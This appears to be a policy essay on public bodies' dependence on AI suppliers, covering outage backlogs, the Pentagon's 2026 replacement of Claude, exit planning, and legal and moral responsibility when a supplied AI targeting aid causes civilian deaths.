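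Each week, staff could compare 200 summaries with the original claims and stop using the model if more than six leave out important evidence. Without an agreed limit, officials will argue about how bad the fault is while managers complain about delays. British police chiefs abandoned a correction for biased face matching a month after ordering it, because forces complained that they were losing leads. The weekly check also becomes less reliable over time. Staff who read only summaries forget what a full claim should contain, so they miss omissions and their count is too low.

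A technician could stop the model without the supplier's help by blocking its address on the ministry's network. This is simple while clerks use the model in a separate window. But over the years, programmers connect it to the software that sorts post, looks for fraud and sends letters, and they seldom record every connection. Blocking the model may then stop payments too. Other products the ministry has bought may also contain the model.

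The fallback could be clerks or a second model that the ministry has already tested. Clerks can lose their skills quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. These doctors were experienced, but a clerk hired after the model arrived may never have learned to do the work without it.

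The ministry has to get its records back in a format its own software can open, and destroy any copies it does not want others to keep. Both tasks become harder as copies spread to logs, backups and subcontractors. To restart the system, the ministry should repeat the acceptance test, enter the decisions that clerks made by hand and work through the backlog. If the supplier has retired the old version, the ministry will restart with a model it has never used.

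### The backlog lasts longer than the outage

Suppose the ministry's clerks can handle 2,000 of the 10,000 daily claims by hand, and the model is unavailable for 18 days, as Anthropic's models were in June 2026. The backlog grows by 8,000 claims a day and reaches 144,000. If the restored system can handle 12,000 claims a day, it has room for only 2,000 old claims on top of the 10,000 new ones, so clearing the backlog takes another 72 days. In general:

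days to clear = days of outage × (daily arrivals − daily capacity by hand) ÷ (daily capacity after restart − daily arrivals)

| Daily capacity by hand | Daily capacity after restart | Claims waiting after 18 days | Further days to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 144,000 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 162,000 | 81 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 108,000 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 144,000 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 11,000 | 144,000 | 144 |

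Here, adding capacity for 2,000 claims a day to the restored system shortens the recovery more than adding the same amount of manual capacity. But manual capacity helps during the outage, when some claimants may be unable to pay their rent. A system that can handle only the normal demand of 10,000 claims a day would never clear the backlog, and a ministry might discover this only after an outage.

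How long each person waits depends on the order in which staff process the claims. If they take the oldest first, nobody waits much more than two weeks. If they take new claims first, perhaps to meet a target for prompt replies, some people who applied on the first day of the outage will wait about three months. Staff could also start with the most urgent claims, but to find them someone would have to read all 10,000, which is the job the ministry gave to the model.

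### Afghanistan, 2021

The Afghan air force was the government's main advantage over the Taliban, and it relied on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. Afghan mechanics could do much of the maintenance on its older, Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters. In 2017 the United States began replacing the Mi-17s with American Black Hawks, which contractors mostly maintained. In January 2021 American advisers estimated that without contractors, none of the air force's aircraft types would remain effective in combat for more than a few months.

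The United States had already promised to withdraw the contractors, along with its troops, in its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban, to which the Afghan government was not a party. As the contractors left in 2021, American advisers tried to guide Afghan mechanics by video call. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to the July 2021 quarterly report of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the aid effort. The fall had other causes too, as the Taliban were advancing and crews were flying their aircraft well beyond the recommended hours between services.

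SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) concludes that the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important single factor in the collapse. It does not separate the effect of withdrawing contractors from that of withdrawing troops, and it also blames fewer American air strikes and the Afghan president's frequent changes of commanders. But it gives strong evidence that the Afghan air force depended on outside support. The air force was not due to become self-sufficient until at least 2030, so the withdrawal came about nine years too early for it to manage alone. The Black Hawk programme had also been phasing out the helicopters that Afghans could best maintain themselves.

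The Afghan government and its allies also left behind biometric equipment and records. They had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs for years, partly to identify bomb-makers and partly to stop commanders drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. In August 2021 the Intercept reported, citing current and former military personnel, that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices for collecting and checking biometric data. It was unclear how much data could be recovered from a captured device, since the main American databases were elsewhere. But in 2022 German security researchers bought a similar device, last used near Kandahar in 2012, on eBay for $68 and found records of 2,632 people on its memory card, including fingerprints and iris scans.

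The Afghan government's own databases may have been more dangerous. *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (Guo and Noori, 2021) describes a payroll system with about half a million records on soldiers and police officers. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. The system had no policy for deleting data, even if the Taliban took over. Nobody has established how often the Taliban have used such records to find people.

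Deleting the payroll early would have caused harm too, because soldiers who were still fighting needed their wages. If such a database is kept encrypted, with very few copies of the key, an official can make the data unreadable at the last moment by destroying the key. But someone with the authority to destroy the key must still do so while the capital is falling, and this doesn't affect copies of the data that other people have already made.

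### The Pentagon and Claude, 2026

The Afghan air force was poor and had few skilled mechanics. The Pentagon had trouble replacing an AI model even though it had plenty of money and engineers and its supplier was American.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it mainly turned large amounts of information into readable intelligence. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

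The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier having any veto over the military, and on 24 February he gave the company three days to agree.

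Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but allowed those that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a legal term for the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national-security system. A memo of 5 March gave the military 180 days to remove Claude.

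The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted as undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems, or see what soldiers typed into it, although Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before use. The Pentagon therefore had far more control than most customers of a hosted model. It also had time to prepare, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

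The Pentagon lacked a fallback for Claude on its classified networks. Before the break with Anthropic, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Yet in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools that American forces were using in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports.

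A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude for the military, told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple. The slow part is finding and rebuilding everything connected to the old model, getting security approval for the new one and retraining people. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement made. Users interviewed for Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* gave 18 months as an upper limit. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff deliberately delayed the switch and others prepared to go back to Claude if the dispute ended.

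Several civilian agencies stopped much more abruptly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The health department announced that it would disable its version, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been sensible to do this a year earlier. The court's order does not describe what happened to the work, so the stops may have done little damage. The agencies may have depended on Claude less than the military did.

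Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir runs, had switched months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

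If they are right, the users who feared it would take 18 months were too pessimistic. But both men had reason to make the move sound easy, and Michael did not explain what the 90 per cent measured. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite on its struggle to remove Claude date from March. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. A comparison of the models' error rates would be better evidence, but the Pentagon has not published one.

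The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rests on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

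Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon could correct this because several American companies wanted its business. A small defence ministry that wanted to use two models might find that only one supplier will install its model on a classified network in that country.

### Exit plans and drills

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to be able to leave a technology supplier that supports critical functions without disrupting their business or harming service to customers. Banks must identify alternatives, plan how to move their data, and have an exit plan that they have "sufficiently tested" and review periodically. European law does not impose the same duty on every welfare ministry, although a missed disability payment can hurt someone more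 than a day without online banking.

A bank can test its exit plan without moving anything. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines give the example of analysing the cost, staff and time needed for a transfer. Such an analysis is worth doing and may reveal that no other supplier offers the service, but it will probably miss the connections that nobody recorded, which are the most likely to cause trouble. There is little public evidence that banks have rehearsed an exit by moving a critical service to another supplier.

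Bank supervisors have come closer to a real test when checking whether banks can recover from cyberattacks. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack damaged the databases of their core systems, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery test. A recovery test is more convincing than a questionnaire, but a bank that can restore its usual system from a backup may still be unable to work without that system's supplier.

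Some public bodies have learned from accidents that they lacked a fallback. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, and many were still down weeks later. The fire also destroyed a storage service that held civil servants' work files and had no backup elsewhere. The government owned the computers and ran the centre itself, but this had not guaranteed a fallback.

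Planned exits can go better. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs in about six months, finishing in October 2025. Email is relatively easy to move because different companies' programs use common formats, and a message means the same after the move. But two AI models can summarise the same claim differently, so a ministry changing models also has to check whether its decisions have changed.

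The welfare ministry could start with a small drill, cutting off the model for one day in a tenth of its offices. Those offices would receive 1,000 claims, handle 200 by hand and have 800 left over. Once the system was restored, they would catch up in four days at its usual pace. The ministry would learn whether its clerks can still handle 2,000 claims a day nationally, or could do so only before the model arrived. It should choose different offices each time and give them little warning, since an office with a month's notice could borrow experienced clerks from elsewhere.

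## Who is legally responsible when a supplied system does harm?

A welfare ministry that stops a faulty model can usually pay the claimants it wrongly refused. An army cannot take back an air strike.

In a hypothetical case, the army of a poor country is fighting rebels on its own territory. Its drones film the roads, and a targeting aid made by a foreign company labels the vehicles in the video. It labels a minibus "armed pickup" with 94 per cent confidence. A captain studies the blurred picture for twenty seconds, sees what might be a gun barrel on the roof and orders a strike. The object is an irrigation pipe, and the strike kills eleven farm workers. The army later learns that the company trained the model mainly on video from another continent and updated it three weeks before the strike. Nobody in the army could test the model, and only the company's engineers could retune it. The company's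 home government had licensed the sale.

### The army that fired

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which lawyers widely accept as customary law. A state answers for everything its armed forces do in a conflict, even when they disobey orders, as West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. The company's mistakes in training the model are probably not acts of the army's state, since a foreign supplier is not normally one of its organs. The families can establish attribution without relying on those mistakes, because the strike itself was an act of the state.

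The breach is harder to prove, because an attack can kill civilians without breaking the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. They also require attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. Many military lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake breaks none of these rules. West follows the lawyer Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who argues that a system that works on probabilities will sometimes be wrong, and that a state that chooses to use one accepts that risk.

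What is feasible depends partly on a force's equipment, so the army could plead that it had no second drone to send. The families could answer that the captain had no grounds for trusting the 94 per cent figure. West argues that commanders may not rely on AI that is worse at identifying targets than the people available to them. An army that has never tested its system cannot know whether the system meets that condition.

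The army's state should have checked for the problem before buying the product. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article makes no exception for states that buy their weapons abroad or have no engineers. A state without experts can hire them, borrow them from an ally, or decline to buy the weapon.

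The defence ministry might still escape the duty because, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, the article defines neither "new" nor "weapon". The ministry could argue that a program that only labels vehicles is not a weapon, or that an update does not make it new. The first argument is weak if officers choose targets by the labels. The second is stronger and, if accepted, would leave the version that killed the farm workers unreviewed. Some states, including the United States, Israel and Turkey, have never joined the protocol. Members need not publish their reviews, so the families may never learn whether anyone carried one out.

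The state may also have endorsed the American-drafted Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by September 2024. One of its measures is that a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built its military AI. Buying a system that those personnel cannot audit would contradict that promise, but the declaration is not binding.

If the strike was unlawful, the state must end the violation, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. The state could promise to stop using the model, but it could not honestly guarantee that the model would stop mistaking pipes for guns, because only the company can correct that error.

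But nobody may be able to demand any of this. It is mainly other states that can bring claims of state responsibility, and the farm workers were citizens of the state that killed them. Foreign courts will normally grant that state immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. That leaves the families with their own country's courts, or a regional human rights court if their government lets individuals use one.

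### The government that licensed the sale

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The article mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether intent is required. Harriet Moynihan's *Aiding and Assisting* (2016), written for Chatham House, takes the middle position that near-certain knowledge that the help will serve an unlawful act is enough to establish intent.

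The supplier state would probably escape responsibility for the first strike under any of these readings. It may have known that the army could not test the model, but it did not know that the model confused pipes with guns. Suppose that newspapers then report the deaths, the supplier state lets the company keep running the system unchanged, and a month later the army bombs another minibus. The families of the second group of victims would have a serious argument under a knowledge test, but almost none under a purpose test, because no official wanted the army to hit a minibus. Under either test, they must first show that the army's own act was wrongful.

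Common Article 1, which opens each of the four Geneva Conventions, commits the parties to "respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions in all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty to influence other states too, and to withhold weapons from a recipient that is likely to use them unlawfully, whatever the exporter intends. The United States denies that the article makes it legally responsible for ensuring that others comply. Even on the Committee's reading, the supplier state would need some reason to expect violations, and it might have none if the recipient army has a clean record and the model is untested.

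The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a state that has joined it to authorise an arms transfer if the state knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes (Article 6). For exports that Article 6 does not prohibit, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the recipient could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains after it has considered ways to reduce that risk.

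The Arms Trade Treaty covers tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and several other kinds of conventional arms, with their ammunition and parts, but it does not list software. A targeting aid built into an armed drone would probably be covered, while the same program sold separately might not be. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. An official applying Article 7 will study the past conduct of the buyer's army, since the official is assessing the risk that it will break the law. The official could make independent testing a condition of the sale, but does not have to find out whether the buyer can test anything.

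Courts can enforce such rules, but the process is slow, as a Dutch case about F-35 parts shows. In 2016 the Dutch government granted a permanent licence that let companies send parts to Israel and other countries. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the trade minister reviewed the licence and let deliveries continue. Oxfam Novib and other groups sued, and in February 2024 an appeal court found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the deliveries to stop.

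The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned that judgment on 3 October 2025 but still required the government to reassess the exports. Dutch law forbids military export licences that conflict with international obligations. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) explains that these obligations include the Arms Trade Treaty and the European Union's common position on arms exports. The minister therefore had to refuse use of the licence if there was a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations. Because assessing that risk was the minister's job and not the court's, the judges gave the government six weeks to reassess it under the correct test.

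The government finished its review on 13 November. A ceasefire had begun a week after the ruling, but ministers thought a month was too short to tell whether it would last. They therefore kept Israel off the licence and promised another review within six months, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). After that review, in mid-May 2026, ministers again kept Israel off the licence and promised a further review within six months, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

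The campaigners got the result they wanted in practice, but the judgment is less useful to anyone challenging an AI export. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the court found no duty to reassess a licence when new information appears. The treaty's criteria apply only if a government chooses to reassess, which gives a cautious minister a reason not to. This weakness matters more for AI than for aircraft parts, because a model may change every month under the same licence.

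Ministers also refused to show parliament the reassessment, saying it contained information that could damage relations with other countries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris* (2025). The exclusion does not cover parts that Dutch companies send to other countries in the F-35 programme. When nobody yet knows which air force will get the finished jet, Dutch officials assess the allied country that receives the parts. If they treated software the same way, they would assess the United States for a Dutch vision model built into an American targeting aid, and not the army that ended up using it.

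### The company that built the model

The company trained the model on the wrong roads, and it alone could have fixed the fault. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, expect companies to look for harm their products may do, prevent or reduce it, and help to repair any harm they cause. A company that followed them carefully would have asked for local video before the sale, but the principles are not legally binding. Kayuni (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa*, suggests that the African Union set regional due-diligence standards for suppliers of surveillance technology in conflict-affected states. He notes that African states seldom check thoroughly how such technology will affect human rights when they buy it.

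If the company is European, EU Regulation 2021/821 on exports of dual-use goods may apply. Under Article 5, an exporter needs permission to export even an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities tell it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that is itself aware of such plans must report them. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, "aware" means having positive knowledge, but exporters should also make enquiries.

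The article covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. A targeting aid designed for armies would instead need a military export licence, and a general-purpose vision model might need no licence at all. A company's own government can penalise it for breaking these rules, but the rules do not provide compensation for the farm workers' families.

The EU's AI Act would not help them either. It excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it mainly regulates what companies sell or use inside the Union. As Burns (2024) points out in *The Real "Brussels Effect" and Responsible Global Use of AI*, the Act does not forbid companies to export AI with features that are illegal in the EU. A European company could therefore offer a ministry in another country a civilian system that scores citizens'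 social behaviour in ways the Act prohibits in the EU, unless an export rule stopped it.

The families could sue the company for selling a defective product. They would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, and the company would blame the captain. A revised EU directive makes such claims easier by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover a targeting aid sold only to a foreign army. In that case, the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, often that of the country where the strike took place.

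An American federal appeals court dismissed similar claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* had mistaken an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. The court held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the targets of an authorised attack, even if they are targeted by mistake. The case concerned American forces, so it would not automatically protect a company supplying a foreign army, but the company would certainly cite it.

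The families of the airliner's victims did eventually receive money, after Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million without admitting liability. The farm workers had no government willing to bring their case, because their own had bombed them.

The army might want to recover its costs from the company, but its contract may not allow this. Goussac and Boulanin stress that the contract determines who is accountable for which risks and failures. A supplier with a strong bargaining position can disclaim responsibility for accuracy, limit damages to the fees paid and require the army to cover any claims by third parties. These terms can leave a poor defence ministry paying for a fault it was not allowed to inspect, though they cannot remove the families' right to sue the company, because the families never signed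 the contract.

Suppliers can be criminally liable if they know what they are helping with. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. The International Criminal Court can try a company's staff but not the company, and its statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is a stricter test than knowledge. In the invented incident, the engineers could not be accomplices to a war crime if the captain made an honest mistake, because no war crime would have occurred.

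### Suing a supplier: WhatsApp and NSO

WhatsApp, itself a technology company, brought the most successful recent lawsuit against a supplier of surveillance technology. It sued NSO Group after NSO's Pegasus spyware was used to attack about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), WhatsApp relied on US federal and Californian computer-crime laws and on its own terms of service, and a federal court in California ruled in its favour in late 2024.

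NSO made two arguments that a maker of targeting software might also make. It claimed the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, but a federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2021 because NSO was a private company, not a state. It also argued that Pegasus's code was a state secret that it could not legally hand over in the United States. WhatsApp's lawyers overcame that objection too, according to their firm, Davis Polk.

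The final damages were modest. In 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, but that October Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. The final judgment was for $4,447,190. Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, and in December she refused to suspend that order during NSO's appeal, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO is appealing the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages.

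Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks. She refused on 16 October because WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting the detail it disclosed, and so had not given "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

People spied on by Pegasus customers have had less success suing NSO than WhatsApp has. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal district. The court first dismissed their case because it found the United States an inconvenient place to hear it. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that NSO can no longer claim this after defending itself at a full trial in California. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer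 NSO Group* reports that an appeals court revived the case, that the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, and that the journalists plan another appeal.

Unlike WhatsApp, the farm workers' families have no servers in California and cannot afford years of litigation. Their complaint is also about what happened on a road in their own country, which an American judge would be even less eager to investigate.

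### The captain and his commander

The captain ordered the strike, but he thought he was attacking rebels. To convict him of attacking civilians, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would have to prove that he meant to. Some earlier war-crimes judgments, including those of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, accepted recklessness, so a prosecutor in another court could argue that it was reckless to order the strike after twenty seconds with a blurred picture and an untested program.

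Prosecutors have been unwilling to go that far in comparable cases without AI. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had been convinced that only insurgents were there. The victims' families also lost their civil claim in 2016, when Germany's highest civil court ruled that the law on official liability does not cover military operations abroad.

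The captain's colonel, who approved the targeting aid, might be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. West quotes the customary rule, under which commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they "knew, or had reason to know" of them and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule does not make the colonel responsible for the program's actions, because a program is not a subordinate, or for the captain's actions if the captain committed no crime.

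The colonel is also responsible for his own decisions. West lists what a commander should know before relying on AI to choose targets, including how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system tells military targets from civilian ones, how often its data are updated and whether it errs on the side of not attacking. The colonel could have answered only the first from his own knowledge. West concludes that the law forbids commanders to use a system unless they are confident it will comply. On that view, the colonel acted unlawfully by deploying the system despite his ignorance. That does not necessarily make it a crime, since carelessness in choosing equipment is more often a matter for military discipline.

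West also borrows Seixas-Nunes's distinction between a malfunction, which is an unforeseeable hardware failure, and an error, which is an unforeseeable software failure. Neither involves human fault, so no one is criminally responsible. But it matters who could have foreseen the failure. The colonel probably could not have predicted that the model would mistake a pipe for a gun, while the company could have discovered it with a few days of local video. After the first strike, the colonel has reason to expect the mistake and must investigate it. The logs he needs may be on the company's servers. If he keeps using the model on the same roads, it will be much harder for him to argue that further deaths were unforeseeable.

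### A gap in the law, or a failure to enforce it?

West reports that critics, including Human Rights Watch, say autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap". They argue that so many people help to build and deploy such a weapon that investigators may be unable to identify who was at fault or prove what anyone intended. West thinks these worries are overblown, because many people also help to build an ordinary missile, and the law has never made someone criminally liable for every civilian death. She sees a possible gap only in the rare case where no human did anything punishable, and even then the state can be responsible.

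Kayuni also thinks the existing rules apply. He argues that using a complicated system does not excuse a defendant who knew the risk, and that relying on AI does not displace command responsibility. His concern is enforcement, because African prosecutions are rare, governments invoke emergency powers, and regional courts get little use. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke is more inclined to blame the rules, arguing that governments and companies lack shared rules for deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm across borders.

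To separate the two problems, we can suppose that enforcement were perfect, with no immunity, no secrecy and a court willing to hear every claim. The families would then probably win against the state whose army bombed the minibus relying on a program it had never tested. They would also have a good negligence claim against the company. Most of what stops them today is therefore a failure of enforcement, as West's and Kayuni's arguments would suggest.

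The supplier state would still escape legal responsibility. It could have known that the army buying the targeting aid was unable to test it, but none of the rules clearly required the state to check before licensing the sale. Those rules, like arms inspections, concern recipients that may break the law, and this army was trying to obey it. Better courts would not close this gap. Whether the licensing officials did something morally wrong is a separate question.

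The main rules, applied to the invented incident, are as follows:

| Party | Rule | What must be proved | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient state | State responsibility for breaches of the laws of war | The army did not do everything feasible to verify the target, or broke another rule | The victims are its own citizens; immunity in foreign courts |
| Recipient state | Article 36, Additional Protocol I | It adopted a new weapon, means or method without a proper legal review | Unclear terms; reviews need not be public |
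| Supplier state | Article 16 on aid or assistance | The strike was wrongful and the supplier state knowingly helped, perhaps with intent | It did not know of the fault before the first strike |
| Supplier state | Common Article 1 | It supplied the system despite expecting violations | States dispute whether the duty extends to other states' conduct |
| Supplier state | Arms Trade Treaty, Articles 6 and 7 | It knew of planned crimes, or ignored an overriding risk of serious violations | Software may fall outside the treaty; no duty to reassess |
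| Company | UN Guiding Principles | It failed to look for and reduce harm | Not binding |
| Company | EU Regulation 2021/821 | It exported without a required licence, or failed to report known plans for abuse | Narrow definition of surveillance products; no compensation |
| Company | Product liability or negligence | A defect or carelessness caused the deaths | Finding a court; wartime defences; blame on the captain |
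| Company staff | Complicity in war crimes | They knowingly, or in some courts purposely, helped with a crime | An honest mistake by the captain is not a war crime |
| Captain | War crime of attacking civilians | He intended to attack civilians or, in some courts, was reckless | He believed they were rebels |
| Colonel | Command responsibility | He knew or had reason to know of subordinates' crimes and failed to act | No subordinate committed a crime |

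## Is it wrong to supply a system that the recipient cannot oversee?

The officials who licensed the targeting aid broke no clear rule by letting it go to an army that could not test it. But a lawful act can still be wrong, and the farm workers' families might reasonably blame those officials and the company's managers as well as the captain. The officials could reply that the army was free to take the risk, or that another country would have sold it something similar.

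### Does responsibility follow control?

The case against the supplier runs like this:

1. Anyone who alone can foresee and prevent a harm must answer for it.
2. When a recipient cannot test or correct a system, only the supplier can foresee and prevent the harm that the system's faults cause.
3. The supplier must therefore answer for that harm.

The second premise is too strong. The army did not know that the model confused pipes with guns, but it knew that it had never tested the model, and it could have chosen targets without the model. It therefore shares responsibility for relying on a system it did not understand, even if the supplier is more responsible for the fault.

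Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that even the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict how the machines will behave, so nobody can fairly hold those people responsible. The company's engineers could not have predicted this particular mistake, but they could have predicted that a model trained on another continent's roads would make more mistakes on these. People are usually responsible for a harm if they could have foreseen that kind of harm.

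Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons altogether. He imagines an aircraft that decides for itself to bomb surrendering soldiers. Its programmers did not choose the attack, its commander did not order it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that using such aircraft is unethical. The targeting aid was not autonomous in this way, since it only labelled a vehicle and a captain gave the order. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and they learn little if the army can tell them only that the program was 94 per cent confident.

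Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's gap exists. They argue that it is negligent to entrust a tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it, and that the negligent person is responsible for the outcome. One of their examples is an instructor who gives a learner driver the keys and doesn't go along. A company that supplies an army it knows cannot test the product looks rather like that instructor. The comparison is imperfect, because a defence ministry is not in the company's care, but it suggests that the company need not refuse if it stays to help the army test and oversee the product.

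Simpson and Müller also consider who is to blame when a bridge collapses. The engineer must build to the required standard, a public inspector must check the work, and drivers must obey the weight limit. This division would suit AI well, except that a weak recipient has no inspector. Its government may have a duty to regulate, as Simpson and Müller argue, but it doesn't have the staff to do so. The work won't get done unless the supplier or the supplier state does some of it.

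The system does not have to be perfect. If society accepts that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one hallucination does not prove that the drug is worse than it should be. Proving that would require counting the cases among everyone who took it. An AI supplier with forty customers might be able to collect enough cases to judge its system this way, but one army with a few dozen strikes could not. Simpson and Müller add that a drug company may be blameless for selling a useful drug and still owe compensation to the people the drug harms. An AI supplier that had tested its system carefully could be in the same position.

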